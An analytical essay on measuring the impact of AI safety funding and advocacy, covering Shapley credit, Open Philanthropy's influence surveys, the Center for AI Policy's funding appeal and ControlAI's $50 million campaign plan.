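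Shapley shares always add up to 100%, but they depend on which parties one counts. Hobbhahn was necessary to his own career, and counting him lowers each of the other three shares from a third to a quarter. Sempere finds the same effect in an invented example of a charity that reminds people in India to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 at $2.20 each if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

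An organization could exploit this by splitting into two legal entities. If one of three necessary groups does so, and both entities are necessary, each of the four resulting groups gets a quarter of the credit. The two entities together then get half the credit, up from a third, for the same work.

The calculation also needs a value for every combination of parties. Three parties have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, but only one combination happened. The values for the others are guesses, usually made by people with a stake in the result.

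Shapley shares can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose two of the three groups have already spent their $20,000. A donor should now fund the third, because $20,000 would produce $50,000 of benefit, even though the group's Shapley share is less than its cost. A commenter on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives a more extreme case, in which a $2 action would complete a project worth $1 billion. Someone who expects only a billionth of the credit would value the action at $1 and let the project fail. Defenders of the method answer that money already spent should count as fixed and only the parties who still have a choice should share the credit.

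But donors who look only at their own counterfactual impact can also go wrong. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either complete a joint project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. Each person can claim 100 from the joint project and only 10 from working alone, so they all join and produce 100 instead of 200. The counterfactual figure is the right one for a donor with one grant to make. A foundation that pays for most of a field should work out the cost and benefit of all its grants together, because its grantees' individual figures will not sum to their combined impact.

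### Asking the people who were influenced

The person whose career changed has less reason than the recruiter to exaggerate the recruiter's role. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran on this principle in late 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people whom it or its advisers expected to do a great deal of good, most of whom were interested in work on humanity's long-term future, and 217 took part.

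Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to name up to four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact. It asked this before showing any list of organizations, so the question didn't prompt them to name groups such as MIRI over influences such as "my mom" or a naturally open mind. Respondents gave 867 answers. Only about 38% named a particular person, organization, publication or discussion group, and only 45% to 50% had any clear link to effective altruism and related communities. When someone named a program that two organizations ran together, Open Philanthropy split the credit between them.

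Respondents then rated 34 organizations, publications and discussion groups on a scale from hindering their impact a lot to helping it a lot. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points and calculated each item's share of the total. No item received more than 10%, though the best received about 40 times as many points as the worst. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter over 100 times as much as the rest, but Rose reports that the distribution looked much flatter.

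Because these are shares of one total, ten groups can't each take credit for everything. Donors can use the shares to compare groups, but they don't measure how much good there was to divide. They would be the same even if every respondent's career turned out to be useless. Respondents also can't observe what they would have done without a program, and they may remember a conference more easily than a blog post that mattered more.

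Rose stresses that the sample consists mainly of success stories, so it includes few people whom a program put off. It also captures influence from about 2015 to 2018 better than earlier or later influence. The answers were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the listed groups and might one day fund the respondents. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and advised readers to mostly ignore its own position in the ranking. Its weighted results, which counted some respondents' answers more than others', ranked OpenAI highly, partly because OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to rate their employer well.

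The funder repeated the survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% of respondents named, among their top four influences, at least one program or organization that the author's team was funding. University groups came up in 25% of responses and 80,000 Hours in 20%. The author uses these results to argue that changing people's careers is quite feasible and that more people should go into such work. The team gave over $150 million in 2025 to recipients including MATS and the course provider BlueDot Impact, so the author was assessing their own field.

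The 60% figure is good evidence that these programs matter to many people who now work on catastrophic risks, but readers can easily mistake it for the programs' share of the credit. If each of those respondents named one funded program and three other influences, the programs would have 15% of the listings. The figure also doesn't show how many people went through the same programs and left the field, which a donor would need to know to calculate the cost of each success.

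Training programs can fill part of that gap by counting where all their graduates go. MATS does this, and readers of the same post used its figures to discuss whether it also supplies researchers to companies that make AI more powerful. One calculated from its alumni analysis that, leaving out independent researchers, about 3 graduates do such work for every 100 in safety. Another, who called MATS graduates "our alumni", put the ratio at 1 to 8. The two figures differ by a factor of four, although anyone could in principle look up the jobs. The difference matters because a graduate who speeds up dangerous AI could cancel the work of several others, though the second commenter thought an average capabilities researcher might offset only a hundredth to a tenth of a safety researcher.

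A count of jobs also leaves out what the graduates would have done otherwise. Many people who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety, and the most talented would often have entered the field without it. The program could learn more by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 60% of them were working in safety two years later, compared with 80% of graduates, the program could reasonably claim credit for about 20 careers for every 100 people it trained.

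### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Even when a program clearly caused someone to become a safety researcher, someone else might have done the same research. According to a 2026 online argument, this also applies to AI companies, which fund safety research because it helps their brand and protects them from lawsuits and regulation. A company spends money on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making its AI more capable. If outsiders supply some of the safety research for free, the company can do less itself and spend the money elsewhere.

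Suppose a company wants $100 million worth of such research and a charity produces $10 million of it. The company then spends only $90 million, so the total is still $100 million and the charity has in effect given the company $10 million. Under these assumptions the charity's counterfactual impact is roughly zero, or slightly negative if the company uses the money to build powerful AI faster. Safety work can also reduce what others do by preventing small accidents that would have frightened companies and governments into doing more.

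The argument's author calls the model simplified and does not conclude that safety work at companies is useless. People who care about preventing catastrophe may do the work better than the staff a company would otherwise have hired. Some research matters for preventing extinction but has little commercial value, so companies would not have someone else do it. The author favors ambitious research of this kind, and favors political advocacy even more.

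The author doesn't measure how closely companies behave like this. If the company in the example cut its spending by only $5 million, half of the charity's work would be a real addition. Companies can also hire only so many good researchers, so an outside group may do work that they wanted but could not staff. And if AI is advancing quickly, doing research a year earlier can be valuable even if a company would eventually have done it.

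For careers, the argument depends on what happens to the runner-up. If a MATS graduate takes a job on a company's safety team, the company gains only the difference between its first and second choices, which respondents in 2024 valued at far less than a whole new person. But if the runner-up then takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains a whole worker. This depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs, which a program's list of successful graduates can't show.

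The argument also weakens a company's adoption of a charity's method as evidence of impact, which is a common kind of evidence. Adoption shows a donor that the work was useful, but companies are most likely to adopt methods that serve their own interests, and those are also the methods they would have been most willing to pay for.

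## The Center for AI Policy's appeal and how funders judge influence

Training programs can count their graduates, but a group that lobbies for a law may have nothing comparable to show for years, because most bills never pass. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which began lobbying the US Congress in 2023 to regulate the most advanced AI, was in this position when it nearly ran out of money in May 2025.

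### What CAIP asked for and claimed

CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal that the group had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year for its staff of ten. Without new money it would close within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, 20 events, and 46 appearances in mainstream media. CAIP had also written a model law that would require private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. His strongest claims of influence, though, were about other people's bills. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits, which he said would make the bills significantly better for safety. Three sponsors had quoted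 CAIP's endorsement in press releases, and CAIP was the only listed endorser of a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of the edited bills passed, which he blamed on a historically unproductive Congress.

A donor can look up the press releases. The edits matter more, but Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms. This is a reasonable excuse, but a large funder could still have asked to speak to one of the offices in private. He also credited CAIP with turning media coverage of AI safety groups from suspicion to support. A former employee later credited other organizations too, and wrote of CAIP's overall impact that "we don't really know".

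Green-Lowe was less hopeful in May 2025 than CAIP had been a few months earlier. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, an appeal from late 2024, described the risk of political gridlock as small, though it warned that Congress might take a long time to pass a law and might not act in 2025. In May, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP would not have the power to steer Congress's agenda for many years, if ever. He thought it was more likely to succeed by having good draft legislation and trusted lobbyists ready when a disaster forced Congress to act.

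Eight funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP): Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. The year before, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, so the earlier support hardly reflected close scrutiny either. The appeal raised too little, and in June 2025 CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It said restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

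One reader of the appeal warned small donors about adverse selection. Large funders often have private information and little reason to criticize a group publicly, so the groups that turn to the public may be the ones that informed funders have rejected. Eight refusals should worry a donor more if the funders judged independently. Suppose each refusal is twice as likely if a group is bad. Eight independent refusals then multiply the odds that it is bad by 256, but if all eight funders followed one person's opinion, the refusals together only double the odds. At least one funder did rely on others' opinions. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, told the group that the fund's verdict came mainly from what people in Washington had said.

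### The good a law would do and its chance of passing

Green-Lowe said that at least one major donor had tried to measure counterfactual impact. As he understood it, the donor estimated how much good CAIP's laws would do if they passed and then looked at how close they had come to passing. This is his paraphrase, and the donor may have used a more careful method.

The test needs a third factor, because a bill can come close to passing without any help from the group that wants the credit:

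impact = good done if the law passes × chance of passage × share of that chance due to the group.

The table applies this to two invented laws. An audit law would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or 5,000 microdooms. A bill that funds voluntary safety standards would lower it by 50 microdooms. The last column counts only people alive today and assumes that the group spends CAIP's $1.6 million on the law.

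| Law | Chance of passage | Group's share | Microdooms averted | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law | 1 in 100 | 10% | 5 | $40 |
| Audit law | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5 | $400 |
| Audit law | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.05 | $4,000 |
| Standards bill | 20% | 10% | 1 | $200 |
| Standards bill | 20% | 1% | 0.1 | $2,000 |

Green-Lowe replied that he did not see why the test counted against CAIP. He said its laws were less likely to pass than those of most other groups but would do much more good. On the table's figures, he is right if the audit law has a better than 1-in-500 chance of passing and the group's share is 10% in both cases. If the group's share of the standards bill is only 1% because many other groups already support it, which he said was true of such bills, the audit law needs only a better than 1-in-5,000 chance.

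The reply is coherent, but a donor can't check the probability it depends on. A bill with a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing fails 99.9% of the time, and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance fails 99.99% of the time, so a donor who sees a bill fail learns almost nothing about which chance it had. Yet the cost per life saved differs tenfold between the two. A group can also raise the estimated benefit by writing a more ambitious bill, and nobody can say how much this lowers its chance of passing. CAIP's bill was less ambitious than it could have been. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence would probably protect people better than audits, but CAIP left it out because congressional staff responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

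He also conceded that CAIP would most likely fail, but argued that even a small chance of success was very valuable because the stakes were so high. Yudkowsky had told his colleagues in 2011 to stop using a similar argument. One in 1,000 is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, but a donor who applied GiveWell's formula would still shrink such a rough estimate severely.

A better objection to the test is that it measures past results. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that makes Congress act, and that CAIP's preparation would raise the chance of a strong law afterward by one percentage point. That is worth 0.2 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 10 microdooms, twenty times the value in the table's second row, even if the bill made no progress in 2024. Green-Lowe pointed to the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 2001, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, passed after the crash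 of 2008. But the group has to survive until the disaster, and CAIP lasted two years. One reader saw this problem and was reluctant to donate unless enough others did too.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In June 2025 Green-Lowe went further and accused the major AI safety funders of having no written scoring rubrics and of leaning toward research because their staff were mostly researchers. A rubric lists criteria and the points an applicant can earn for each. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services. Those competitions published their scores, and a housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance.

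Green-Lowe's evidence included the rejection letters. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and said its counterfactual impact did not meet an especially high bar for lobbying groups. Longview said only that it had more promising options. Neither funder gave a score or a benchmark. Green-Lowe asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited for $2 million. He wrote that if he had known the answer in 2023, he might have turned the job down and saved the donors their money.

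He sent the five largest institutional donors (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) an advance copy a week before publishing, so that they could correct factual errors. Several people sent corrections, none of which he thought affected his main point. Individual grantmakers also gave him some answers:

- One worried that groups would chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a rubric can also score the quality of meetings, and that restaurants don't cheat hygiene inspections by washing more dishes.
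- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another had once suggested comparing projects by microdooms averted per dollar. He had since decided that correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

Green-Lowe was willing to be judged by numbers. In 2024 he had sent one prospective donor a 15-page estimate of the microdooms CAIP had averted, though the public appeal contained no such figure. But a rubric that counted meetings and papers would not have settled the question he cared about most, which was how much a meeting lowers the risk compared with a paper. If funders could not estimate even the order of magnitude, he argued, they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he took to be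 advocacy. However, funders would need the same kind of estimate to decide which category is most effective.

Funders do publish criteria, as Green-Lowe acknowledged in Open Philanthropy's case. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, a call for proposals, lists an applicant's theory of change (how the work should lead to the result), track record, strategic judgment, handling of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a similar list and adds that the fund will support a project with a vaguer case if it seems good enough. The Long-Term Future Fund averages scores from −5 to +5 and has required an average of 2.9, but it doesn't say what earns a 3. Applicants can therefore find out what funders look at but not how much each item counts, so Green-Lowe's narrower complaint about missing points and weights is correct.

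The evidence that the funders lean toward research is weaker. Green-Lowe classified their staff from public profiles, giving half credit for some political experience and 15% for a little, and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. The ratio falls to about 2 to 1 if the borderline cases count fully as political experts, and rises to 15 to 1 if only the clear cases count. A funder that preferred research for good reasons would also hire researchers. The subjects in the call for proposals fit his suspicion. They run from technical governance to threat modeling, and even the entry on law, as Coefficient Giving describes it, is mainly about developing and vetting legal frameworks. None of the six is lobbying, although existing organizations could apply for general support.

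Since then, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has added political experience to its staff but has not moved toward more formal procedures. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reported that investigations had become shorter and that a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. One $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. The team had also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

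Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI and now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, described a shortage of staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). His team had closed its call for proposals to spend more time finding founders for projects it wanted to exist. He explained that a good group can lack money because its extra spending falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, because it wants other funders, or because nobody has had time to look at it. An applicant that doesn't know which of these applies can't tell whether a rejection is a judgment of its work.

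### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving also makes a claim about leverage. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it also advises other donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it told prospective donors that it can typically point them to grants it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. The summary at the top makes the same claim without presenting it as Coefficient Giving's belief.

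It gave four reasons. Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, such as funding certain conservative policy groups. Many organizations need money from several sources to be credible or independent. Other donors can correct for Coefficient Giving's blind spots. And AI safety is underfunded, receiving about a twentieth of the philanthropic money that goes to climate change.

The last reason can't support the ratio. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal dollar is also unusually valuable, which raises both sides of the comparison. The second reason supports the ratio only in part. Coefficient Giving noted that when a group limits how much it takes from Good Ventures, one outside dollar can unlock about one more from Good Ventures. If a dollar given to that group does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the two dollars together do 2v. The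 unlocked dollar would have done 1 elsewhere, so the gain is 2v − 1. When v is 1, the match adds nothing. For a gain of 2, the group must already be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and for a gain of 5, it must be 3 times as good.

This claim is easier to accept than eight lives per dollar, because the number of lives at stake cancels out, as in any comparison within AI safety, and because the claim has an upper limit. Coefficient Giving also doesn't keep the money it recommends, though it gains influence over more giving and its grantees benefit. But the same staff estimate both halves of the ratio, and an outsider usually can't tell which of Good Ventures' grants was the marginal one. The margin has probably also moved since 2025, because the technical safety, security and training part of Coefficient Giving's portfolio is expected to grow from $351 million that year to $1 billion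 or more in 2026.

A critic commenting under Muehlhauser's *lukeprog's quick takes* gave a particular reason to doubt the estimates for projects that Good Ventures avoids. The critic expected Coefficient Giving to be least accurate where Good Ventures, its main partner, has strong views about reputation, because the two have to stay on good terms. Muehlhauser replied to other parts of the criticism, saying that plenty of money was available for right-of-center policy work but good opportunities were scarce.

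An outside panel could test part of the claim. Coefficient Giving could give the panel an unlabeled mix of grants, some recommended to other donors and some that Good Ventures had barely approved. If the panel usually preferred the grants recommended to other donors, that would be real evidence, although it could hardly show whether those grants were twice as good or five times as good.

Even with an accurate ratio, a donor choosing between AI safety and mosquito nets still needs to know the cost per life saved. If Good Ventures' marginal $1 million averts half a microdoom, that spending saves a life for every $250, and the recommended grants save one for every $50 to $125. If it averts a thousandth of that, the recommended grants cost $50,000 to $125,000 per life saved.

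### Advocacy against research

One writer argued online in 2026 that individual donors should fund lobbying instead of research. US charities can do only limited lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, as CAIP was, can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations avoid them. The writer therefore compared gifts with the same after-tax cost. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For this donor, lobbying is the better choice only if a dollar spent on it does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity.

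The author argued that it does, because companies can ignore safety research until a law makes them use it, and because hardly anyone pays for the lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers a single group, while the second appears to include big technology companies' lobbying on every subject. It also leaves out the $20 million Anthropic had given to another advocacy group. But the gap is large by any count, since lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI issues in the first nine months of 2025.

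A large gap doesn't show that a dollar will do much to close it. If influence were proportional to spending, another $1 million would raise the safety side's share of influence from 0.3% to 1.2%, which could be a bargain or could change no votes. The case for funding advocacy is stronger if research and advocacy need each other. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. If results depend on the product of the two numbers, then starting from three researchers and one advocate, adding a researcher raises the product from 3 to 4, while adding an advocate raises it to 6. This reasoning doesn't apply to technical research that companies adopt voluntarily.

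The author also reported finding only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A commenter named five more among the grants above $1 million alone, and the author conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was a poor method. None of the five recipients was a lobbying group, so the correction weakens the claim about policy work more than the claim about lobbying. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps where Coefficient Giving and other funders receive few promising applications, which suggests that a lack of money isn't the only constraint.

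Advocacy can also do harm. The former CAIP employee, who wants more of it, accepted that it could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, while a failed research grant usually wastes only the money. If advocacy did harm, the group's share in the passage test would be negative, and a more ambitious law would make the result worse. Donors would need to know which lobbyists are good at their work, but one experienced donor in the discussion said this is hard to tell because lobbying is so opaque. That donor's favorite group writes a lot about what it does.

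## ControlAI's 2026 appeal for $50 million a year

In April 2026 the lobbying group ControlAI asked for $50 million a year to secure an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimated that ControlAI had about a 10% chance of success with that budget, which they called a long shot, and about a 30% chance with $500 million. The Center for AI Policy, another lobbying group, had asked the public for $1.6 million without estimating its odds of success.

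### How ControlAI reached 10%

ControlAI based its plan on more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard anyone explain that AI might cause human extinction. A single honest conversation was often enough to win their support, so Miotti and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to a ban was lack of awareness. They also expected less resistance than most campaigns face, because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their party or income. By their figures, the fight over abortion cost roughly $400 million in the US in 2024. They thought a campaign against extinction could cost much less because it would not involve two sides trying to outspend each other.

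A footnote listed the main barriers they had considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
- Its cautious estimates hold up, such as how many views of an ad a dollar buys.
- The approach works at about $50 million a year, and donors keep giving if a ban takes longer than a year.
- Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the US and in two or three other major countries.
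- The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to choose measures that work.
- The US, China and other major powers join the ban, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter those that stay out.

If all six steps were equally hard, ControlAI would need a 68% chance of passing each one to have a 10% chance overall. A 50% chance at each step would give it a 1.6% chance overall. The 30% estimate requires about an 82% chance at each step, including the one in which China either joins or is deterred.

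Miotti and colleagues, however, guessed their figures instead of multiplying probabilities. One of them explained in the online discussion that two of the three had guessed separately and both had arrived at figures close to 10% and 30%. The one replying had first given each barrier a probability, but worried that adding more barriers would lower the answer indefinitely, and so went with instinct. The exercise still led this author to a lower guess than they would have made before it. The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence because both people work on the same campaign and have seen the same results.

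### What the figures imply for a donor

By ControlAI's own estimate, the first $50 million adds ten percentage points, or 0.2 points per million dollars. The next $450 million adds 20 points, or about 0.04 per million, which is less than a quarter as much per dollar.

The figure of 0.2 points per million dollars is probably too high even if the 10% is right. Miotti and colleagues hoped for a ban "in the next few years", and three years at $50 million a year would cost $150 million, which lowers the return to 0.07 points per million. They also said the $50 million was very rough and could be from $30 million to $80 million. The calculation also assumes there is no chance of a ban without this money. If governments had a 4% chance of agreeing to one anyway, the first $50 million would add only 6 points.

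The appeal invited individuals considering gifts of $100,000 or more to get in touch. If every dollar counts equally, a $100,000 gift raises the chance of a ban by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. But Miotti and colleagues described $50 million a year as roughly what it would take to have a concrete chance at all. If they meant a threshold, $100,000 given to a campaign that raises only $10 million could achieve almost nothing.

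If a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points, a 10% chance of a ban saves 400 million of the people alive today in expectation. For $50 million, that is eight lives per dollar, the same as Salamon's 2009 figure. A donor who thinks a ban would lower the risk by only 5 points would still expect to save a life for every $1.25. For this donor, ControlAI is a better choice than a charity that saves a life for $5,000, unless the 10% estimate is more than 4,000 times too high.

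One reader argued for a bigger budget without using the 10%. The reader multiplied a 1% to 5% chance of doom by a year of world economic output ($111 trillion) and concluded that the world should spend at least $1.1 trillion on the problem. This calculation leaves out leverage. An expected loss of $1.1 trillion justifies spending that much only if the money removes the whole risk.

Miotti and colleagues were much more specific about how they would spend the money. With $50 million a year, they could hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. They could also match their British operation in every other G7 country. About $16 million would go to advertising, which would buy 1.8 billion views at a typical price of $9 per thousand. On a pessimistic assumption, it would buy 800 million views in the US, enough for a tenth of American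 adults to see the ads about 30 times each. They thought people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it.

A donor can check most of these numbers against advertising prices and salaries, but they are mainly relevant to the second barrier in the footnote. There is no similar evidence for the fourth or sixth. On the fourth, a voter can remember an ad about superintelligence and still care more about ten other issues. The sixth depends on governments that ControlAI may never meet.

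### The dispute over the headline

The appeal was first titled "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". One reader voted strongly against it as clickbait, because the only argument for the headline was a footnote saying the probabilities were "produced mostly by gut feeling". The reader thought the rest was reasonable, offered to reverse the vote if the title changed, and suggested plainer titles about how ControlAI would spend the money. Another complaint was that the text did not explain why the second estimate was 30% and not 3%, 0.3% or 0.003%.

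A critic who thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances asked whether it had a forecasting track record, and advised it to start building one if not. Someone objected that this came close to concern trolling (opposition disguised as helpful advice). They argued that success at betting on future events in prediction markets might not show much about whether a person can run a nonprofit or foresee its results, and that people could fake such a record by opening several accounts and showing only the luckiest. The critic answered that any record of accurate forecasts would be enough, such as annual reports showing that the organization usually predicted its costs and results correctly.

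ControlAI could easily produce that kind of record, because its work yields results that anyone can count within months. Before a vote on a bill, for example, it could publish how many MPs it expects to vote its way. A bad record on such questions would be a strong reason to ignore the 10% figure, though a good one would not show that ControlAI can predict a treaty.

ControlAI's defenders said that people on the forum often express their confidence as rough probabilities. This is a fair defense of publishing the number, because a donor learns much more from "about 10%" than from "a real chance", and critics can disagree with it precisely. A co-author of the appeal added that public opinion and politics are too chaotic to model well, so any model would ultimately depend on guesses.

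The same author's worry about adding barriers is also partly right. Suppose someone starts from ControlAI's 10% and adds six more possible problems, each with a 90% chance of being avoided. The estimate falls to about 5%, and another six would bring it below 3%. If the original six probabilities already allowed for these problems, adding them counts them twice. This explains why a long list can give too low an answer, but it doesn't help a donor choose between 10% and 1%. A donor who can't trust the multiplication also has no particular reason to trust the instinct that replaced it.

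ControlAI soon changed the title "so that we don't risk being clickbaity", although the author who announced the change still thought the original was acceptable. The reader who had voted against the post was satisfied and changed their vote. One defender thought, with some justification, that the new title was slightly worse. The old title made it clear to donors that the plan would probably fail. The new one, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, gives the budget but not the odds and could easily lead readers to think $50 million is enough, though the 10% and 30% figures stayed in the text.

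### Whether the campaign could backfire

Another objection was that ControlAI might make things worse. Warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, a critic argued, because ambitious people heard that the technology was powerful and decided to build it. The critic added that politicians want power too, so convincing them that AI could be a superweapon might start an arms race. The critic thought only a mass movement willing to overrule people at the top could do any good.

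One of the appeal's authors replied that Sam Altman was already an entrepreneur and Dario Amodei already an AI researcher, so each had continued in his profession. Decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favor caution if those people understand the danger. Someone else pointed out that politics had limited nuclear weapons fairly well, and the reply was that politics had also created them. A supporter of ControlAI thought the possible damage was limited because many powerful people already knew about AI.

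If the campaign could backfire, its leverage might be negative. Suppose again that it has a 10% chance of producing a ban that lowers the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points, which is an expected reduction of 5 points. If it also has a 25% chance of starting a race that raises the risk by 20 points, the expected reduction falls to zero. A larger budget could then increase the harm as well as the benefit.

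One defender of the plan considered extinction practically certain without a global ban, and argued that there was no need to weigh each possible side effect because no ban is possible without mass awareness. That reasoning makes sense for someone so pessimistic, since an AI race set off by the campaign could hardly raise a risk already close to 100%. But it fails for a donor who puts the risk at 10%, because a ban would then remove at most 10 percentage points. If the campaign has a 10% chance of achieving a ban, it lowers the risk by at most 1 point on average. A 5% chance of setting off a race that adds 20 points would raise the risk by 1 point, which cancels the benefit.

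In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning and mainly thought that "super" sounded better than "artificial". Nothing connects his remark to ControlAI, but it shows that a leader can pick up the word without the warning attached to it. This is why Miotti and colleagues insist on talking about extinction and not about AI in general.

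### What ControlAI has counted

ControlAI's best evidence comes from Britain, where it started writing to politicians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. Its *2025 Impact report* lists more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in several countries, over 110 British supporters, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), added that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support its campaign. More than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's website to send over 160,000 messages to their representatives, and its team had fewer than 15 people.

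ControlAI's records are unusually good for a lobbying group, though they are most reliable as totals. According to the appeal, about one employee had met 18 members of Congress and briefed over 90 congressional offices in five months. A later account gives the same totals for about nine months and 1.2 employees, which would more than halve the monthly rate per employee.

One reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth employees in Washington would do. One of ControlAI's leaders expected them to do at least as well as the first two, because they would inherit a tested script and a list of supporters. That is plausible, but the lawmakers who agree to meet first may be the easiest to convince. The same reader thought at least 90% of ControlAI's growth should be in the US, because Washington pays little attention to what other countries do. If so, success in Britain is weaker evidence for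 the 10% figure than ControlAI hopes. One of its leaders answered that two or three highly motivated smaller countries could start the process and let the US take over later.

### The comparison with eight British campaigns

lgonza and a coauthor compared ControlAI's British results with those of eight other campaigns to find out whether they were impressive. By May 5, 2026, sixteen months after it started, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three employees did this work. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed.

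That rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, so it can't be applied to those who ignored the invitation. It also leaves out many signatures. If it covers all of the roughly 160 meetings, about 78 politicians signed after a meeting, and the other 47 signatories signed by email or before their meeting began. The comparison attributes 5 to 10 signatures to messages from constituents alone.

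The coauthors concluded that ControlAI was the fastest in the group or close to it. The figures below come from their data. Only five of the nine campaigns allow a useful comparison of speed.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians recruited per year | Members of the House of Commons per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 45 | 35 | 1 to 2 |
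| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 118 | 118 | 10 to 20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against climate policies) | 17 | 17 | 0.5 to 2 |

ControlAI looks very fast in the first column partly because about half of its Westminster signatories are in the House of Lords, whose members don't face elections. Among MPs, it recruited at the same pace as Zero Hour and at well under half the pace of the People's Pledge. The coauthors wrote that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but by their own estimates, two of the campaigns had fewer people working on Parliament, and the People's Pledge had a smaller total staff.

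The other four campaigns show little about speed. The Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty group Results UK built up their memberships over 15 and 40 years, so a yearly average makes them look slow. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors, or 6.8% of them, in two months. The coauthors compare this with 8.9% of parliamentarians for ControlAI. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster, but 32 of ControlAI's 125 signatories sit in other parliaments. The 93 at Westminster make up 6.6% of that total.

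The coauthors looked for a variety of well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder for ControlAI than a comparison with average campaigns. A better design would cover the first sixteen months of every campaign that asked parliamentarians to sign something, including the forgotten ones, and define what counts as a signature before looking at the results.

They made a strong argument that ControlAI started at a disadvantage. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already passed a climate law. Before ControlAI's campaign, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. But ControlAI's request was less radical than its subject, since its statement calls for binding regulation of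 the most powerful AI systems, which it says the British government had already promised.

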